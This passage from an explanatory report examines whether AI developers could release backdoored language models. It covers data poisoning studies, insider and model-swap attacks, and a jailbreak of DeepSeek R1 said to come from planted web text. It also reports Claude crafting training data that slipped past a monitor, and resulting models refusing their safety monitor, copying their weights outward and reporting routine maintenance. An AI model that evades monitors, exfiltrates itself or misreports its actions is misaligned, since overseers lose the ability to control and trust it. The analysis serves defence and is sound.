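Those reasons are sound for DeepSeek's app, but they don't apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own server. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes the order's claim that the models themselves "may contain malware". The evidence that follows is a set of vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the models. When asked about the ban, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security. Boston 25 News reports that DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

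On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the committee on China published the findings of a seven-month investigation. They want Congress and the government to bar all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They found that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is true of any large model, and the finding describes a gap in testing rather than a discovered backdoor. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have evidence that the public can't see. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three companies the committees investigated immediately responded to a request for comment.

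Commercial interests also affect how officials and companies talk about backdoors. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cited an unnamed source who said the administration might focus on possible backdoors instead of banning the models outright. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted that vague warnings would be enough to make regulated companies avoid the models. Such warnings would protect American developers from cheaper competitors, whether or not the danger was real. China protects its own market more directly. Its internet regulator must approve every generative AI service and has approved no leading American model, according to Help Net Security.

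A ban on named developers can stop an agency from downloading a model directly, but it is harder to enforce on derivatives. The House Homeland Security Committee concedes that a renamed derivative is far harder to find than a piece of phone equipment. An agency could comply with the DeepSeek order and still unknowingly run a supplier's product built on DeepSeek's weights. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* leads to a different precaution, which is to buy AI from several vendors and get testing tools from someone independent of them. Neither step requires the buyer to guess which developer or country has poisoned a model.

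## Could a developer release a poisoned model without knowing it?

A developer could, in principle, release a poisoned model without knowing it. Developers build models from text, examples and weights that come from other people, and an attacker who tampers with any of these can poison the resulting model. Checking where the model came from doesn't protect users, because the files really do come from the developer's account. Researchers have created backdoors with small amounts of planted text, but nobody has clearly documented an attacker doing this to a released model.

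### Planted text in public training data

Developers pre-train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents there and choose their content and location, but the developer's software may never find them, its filters may discard them, and later training may undo their effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation.

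Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents. Researchers had assumed that it depended on their share of the training data. In the paper's experiments, the 250 documents mentioned earlier were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger. The largest of the 72 models were trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but they needed no more poisoned documents. With only 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked.

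The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest models and about six million for a model trained on ten trillion tokens. One person could write or generate 250 web pages but would struggle to get six million into the data unnoticed. If the number of documents needed stays constant, a bigger dataset helps the attacker because it draws on more places to plant text.

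The attacker still has to guess how many planted documents will reach the model. Suppose a developer's software finds 40% of them and its filters keep half of those. The attacker then needs to plant 1,250 documents to get 250 through. If the filters instead keep only one in twenty of the documents found, only 25 of the 1,250 get through, which is far too few.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a mild payload, because they could measure it straight after pre-training. A model at that stage hasn't yet learned to refuse harmful requests or work as an agent, so researchers can't easily tell whether a backdoor for either purpose works. The team also trained a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned two finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In both cases, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For the finished models,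 raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant, or whether a backdoor for agents would need more documents. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

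### Which payloads survive later training?

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether poisoning survives later training. The researchers trained models of five sizes, up to seven billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They turned the models into assistants by fine-tuning them on good answers and then training them to prefer better answers to worse ones. The attacker controlled 0.1% of the pre-training data but did not know which chat template the developer would use and could not influence the later training.

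| Payload | Needs a trigger? | Result after the later training, with 0.1% of the data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating the private text in its prompt | Yes | Survived; above one billion parameters, it leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
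| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

Even before safety training, the models had never learned to give coherent answers to harmful requests, so that training doesn't explain the last result. A more capable model might learn to give such answers from the same data.

Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish payload. It still survived when they poisoned 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, but a tenth of that may not have been enough. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with about 168,000 tokens and worked with 420,000, so the two studies roughly agree on how much poison this payload needs. For the more useful payloads, the evidence stops at 0.1%. Hu and colleagues' command-line backdoor, described earlier, also used up to 0.1%.

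Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. The altered text would make up just under 0.3% of the dataset they used. But the estimate covers only how much text an attacker could change, and Wikipedia's editors would probably notice a campaign near that size.

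Filters are more likely to catch some payloads than others. A program can easily spot gibberish because the words are unpredictable, but a page that praises one brand of printer looks like any other page. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers put harmless backdoors into their own training data and check whether the backdoors still work at the end of training. Running this test on a leading model would resolve much of the uncertainty left by these smaller experiments.

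### Did one person poison DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that the researcher Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" through public code. Their only source is a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), *Poison in the Pipeline*, and its evidence is much weaker than that wording suggests.

Pliny the Liberator had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub. In early 2025, R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt named Pliny and asked it to free itself from its rules. R1 had no internet connection at the time, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that it must have learned this response from the GitHub collection during training. The timing also fitted a July 2024 prediction that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

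The post includes no examination of DeepSeek's training data, no count of how often the prompt worked and no comparison with a prompt that named somebody else. CAISI's tests later that year showed that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak anyway, so R1 might have responded the same way to an invented name.

The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. Pliny said this one worked through the model's search tool, which found text he had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while working. He added that the same text could poison a model trained on it. Pliny's text can therefore affect a model without being in its training data, though this doesn't refute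 the account of R1, which was reportedly offline.

R1's training data quite likely included text about Pliny, who was well known online. It is still unknown whether his repository caused the jailbreak, but people could test this. R1's weights are public, so anyone can run the prompt offline with twenty other names, and DeepSeek can search its own data for Pliny's text. Even if both tests supported the claim, they would show only that a model can learn a jailbreak from web text. An attacker who wants to harm other users has to plant a payload that works against them, which is a different and probably harder task.

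### Insiders and outside suppliers

The datasets for post-training are smaller and more carefully chosen than web text. Most of them are private, so Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attacker usually needs an insider to reach them. An insider can choose individual examples, study the company's filters and perhaps try out an early version of the model. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business. They also suspect that companies check post-training data less strictly than web text, because companies expect attacks from outside.

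An insider can't control what colleagues do next. Another team may train the model further, drop the dataset or notice something odd in a test, and the company may release a different version. The insider also risks prosecution, and access records can narrow the list of suspects to a few people.

Outsiders can also reach some of this data. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning examples from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Banerjee and Aarne mention users who deliberately give good ratings to bad answers, an attack that works if the developer trains on those ratings.

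Small developers are more exposed because they rely on public datasets. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) examines shared collections of worked reasoning on Hugging Face and GitHub, the most popular of which get tens of thousands of downloads a month. Its attack alters the reasoning but keeps the questions and correct answers, so a developer who checks the answers will find nothing wrong. A volunteer who fine-tunes a model on a poisoned dataset could then upload the model without knowing it is poisoned.

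### Training data that looks harmless

Developers can screen data before they train on it, but two studies from late 2026 give reasons not to rely on this. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (October 2026) gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen training data. They told Claude to write data that would pass the monitor but make a small research model misbehave. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

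According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), the rules excluded any dataset in which the monitor flagged more than 10% of the examples or more than 100 examples. One dataset that passed was about a school of beekeeping that disturbs the hives as little as possible. A model trained on it described its safety monitor as a device for watching thoughts and wrote that it would not switch the monitor on. Another model copied its own weights to an outside server during a test and reported only routine maintenance.

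The researchers deliberately made the game easier for Claude by letting it practise against the monitor and not requiring it to imitate real training data. Infobae reports that in a planned follow-up, only a small part of the data will be harmful. The study also looked for broad misbehaviour, not a backdoor, so a developer's ordinary safety tests might catch the misbehaviour before the model is released. The study is good evidence that a monitor can miss harmful data, but weak evidence that an outsider could get such data into a company's model and keep the effect hidden.

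*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found that poisoned data that does almost nothing on its own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean data. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that contained a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists from requests without the name, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained the name, and never if it didn't.

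The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at small tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they made 80% of the examples clean, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, but it was only 4.5% under ordinary instructions.

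The likely explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. Someone who falls ill whenever they eat rice with prawns can't tell which is to blame until they have eaten plain rice and stayed well. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, and the model mostly links German with the task. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the influence of German, so the model links German with the name instead. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

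L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity between the two kinds, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for the model to link the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76% if q = 1, while adding any number leaves it at 3% if q = 0. Because the constants are illustrative, the close match between 76% and the measured 72% is not independent support for the explanation.

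A developer could therefore train a test model on a supplier's data alone, see nothing unusual, and then create the backdoor by mixing that data with its own. The attacker has to rely on the developer having similar data, because the German answers disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions. They tested only small language models, mostly with adapters. When they trained all the weights of one model, the backdoor usually faded as training went on.

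These results also show that the number of poisoned examples isn't always the only thing that matters. *Homeopathic Learning* found that more clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the share of poisoned examples seemed to matter, since 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. That attack made a model fonder of Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but the researchers could not produce the reverse. So even an attacker who controls the data can't be sure that a particular trigger and payload will work together.

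*Winter Soldier* tested pre-training, which neither of the late-2026 studies did. In its experiments, models learned secret answers to secret prompts after less than 0.005% of the tokens were altered, although neither the prompts nor the answers appeared in the data. The paper proposes this as a way for dataset owners to find out who has trained on their data. An attacker could in principle use a similar method, and a filter that searched the data for the trigger or the payload would find neither.

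### A swapped or already poisoned model

Instead of tampering with the training data, an attacker can train a poisoned model separately and replace the developer's weights with it, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack. This gives the attacker full control over the weights and time to test them, but the attacker still has to get into the developer's systems and guess what the developer will do to the model afterwards. Users get the backdoor exactly as the attacker built it if the swap happens just before release, but after an earlier swap it has to survive the rest of the training.

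Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each saved copy of the weights and verify it at every stage. Checksums work well for this because the developer has the original file, but an insider who is allowed to sign could still sign a poisoned copy.

Banerjee and Aarne worry less about attackers who edit the weights directly, for example by adding random noise, because the model would suddenly make more errors than its earlier saved copies. That may be too optimistic now that Microsoft has presented Lazarus, which edits only a few neurons. Such a small edit probably wouldn't noticeably increase errors, although it would still change the checksum.

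A checksum won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the starting model when the developer downloaded it. The company behind Cursor built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, in which nobody has reported a backdoor, and many small publishers start from a model that a stranger has already modified. An attacker who poisons a starting model has tested the backdoor but doesn't know who will build on the model or how much more they will train it.

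A developer's model can also pick up a problem from training on another model's answers, even if the developer never uses that model's weights. Some developers train one general model on the answers of several specialised ones. Clarke and colleagues warn that if one specialist has a hidden trait, the new model might show it only in that specialist's subject, with the other specialists' answers serving as the clean data. Tests on other subjects would then miss it.

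### Is this better than publishing one's own model?

The attacker's main advantage is the developer's reputation. A backdoor in a leading developer's model could reach millions of users, including careful companies that would never download a model from an unknown source. Planted web text could also affect several developers at once, because they collect much of the same material.

An attacker who plants text gives up a great deal of precision in return. Someone who publishes a poisoned model can make fifty versions, test them all and upload the best. Someone planting text has to wait for the next model, which may take half a year, and can't test it until its release. They can rehearse on another model, and Souly and colleagues' findings suggest that a small model would be a fair guide to how many documents a larger one needs. But a rehearsal can't include the developer's private filters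 and later training. Insiders and people who swap the weights can test much more, but they have to get inside the company.

An attacker who fails to poison a model with web text can leave the documents online until the developer trains another, but those documents can also become evidence. A publisher who poisons a model can keep the training data secret, whereas an honest developer has the data and good reason to search it. Once someone discovers the trigger, the developer can look for documents that contain it and try to find out who wrote them. This would be much harder if the documents were lists of numbers and the trigger were an ordinary first name. A search for the trigger would find nothing in data like that of *Winter Soldier*.
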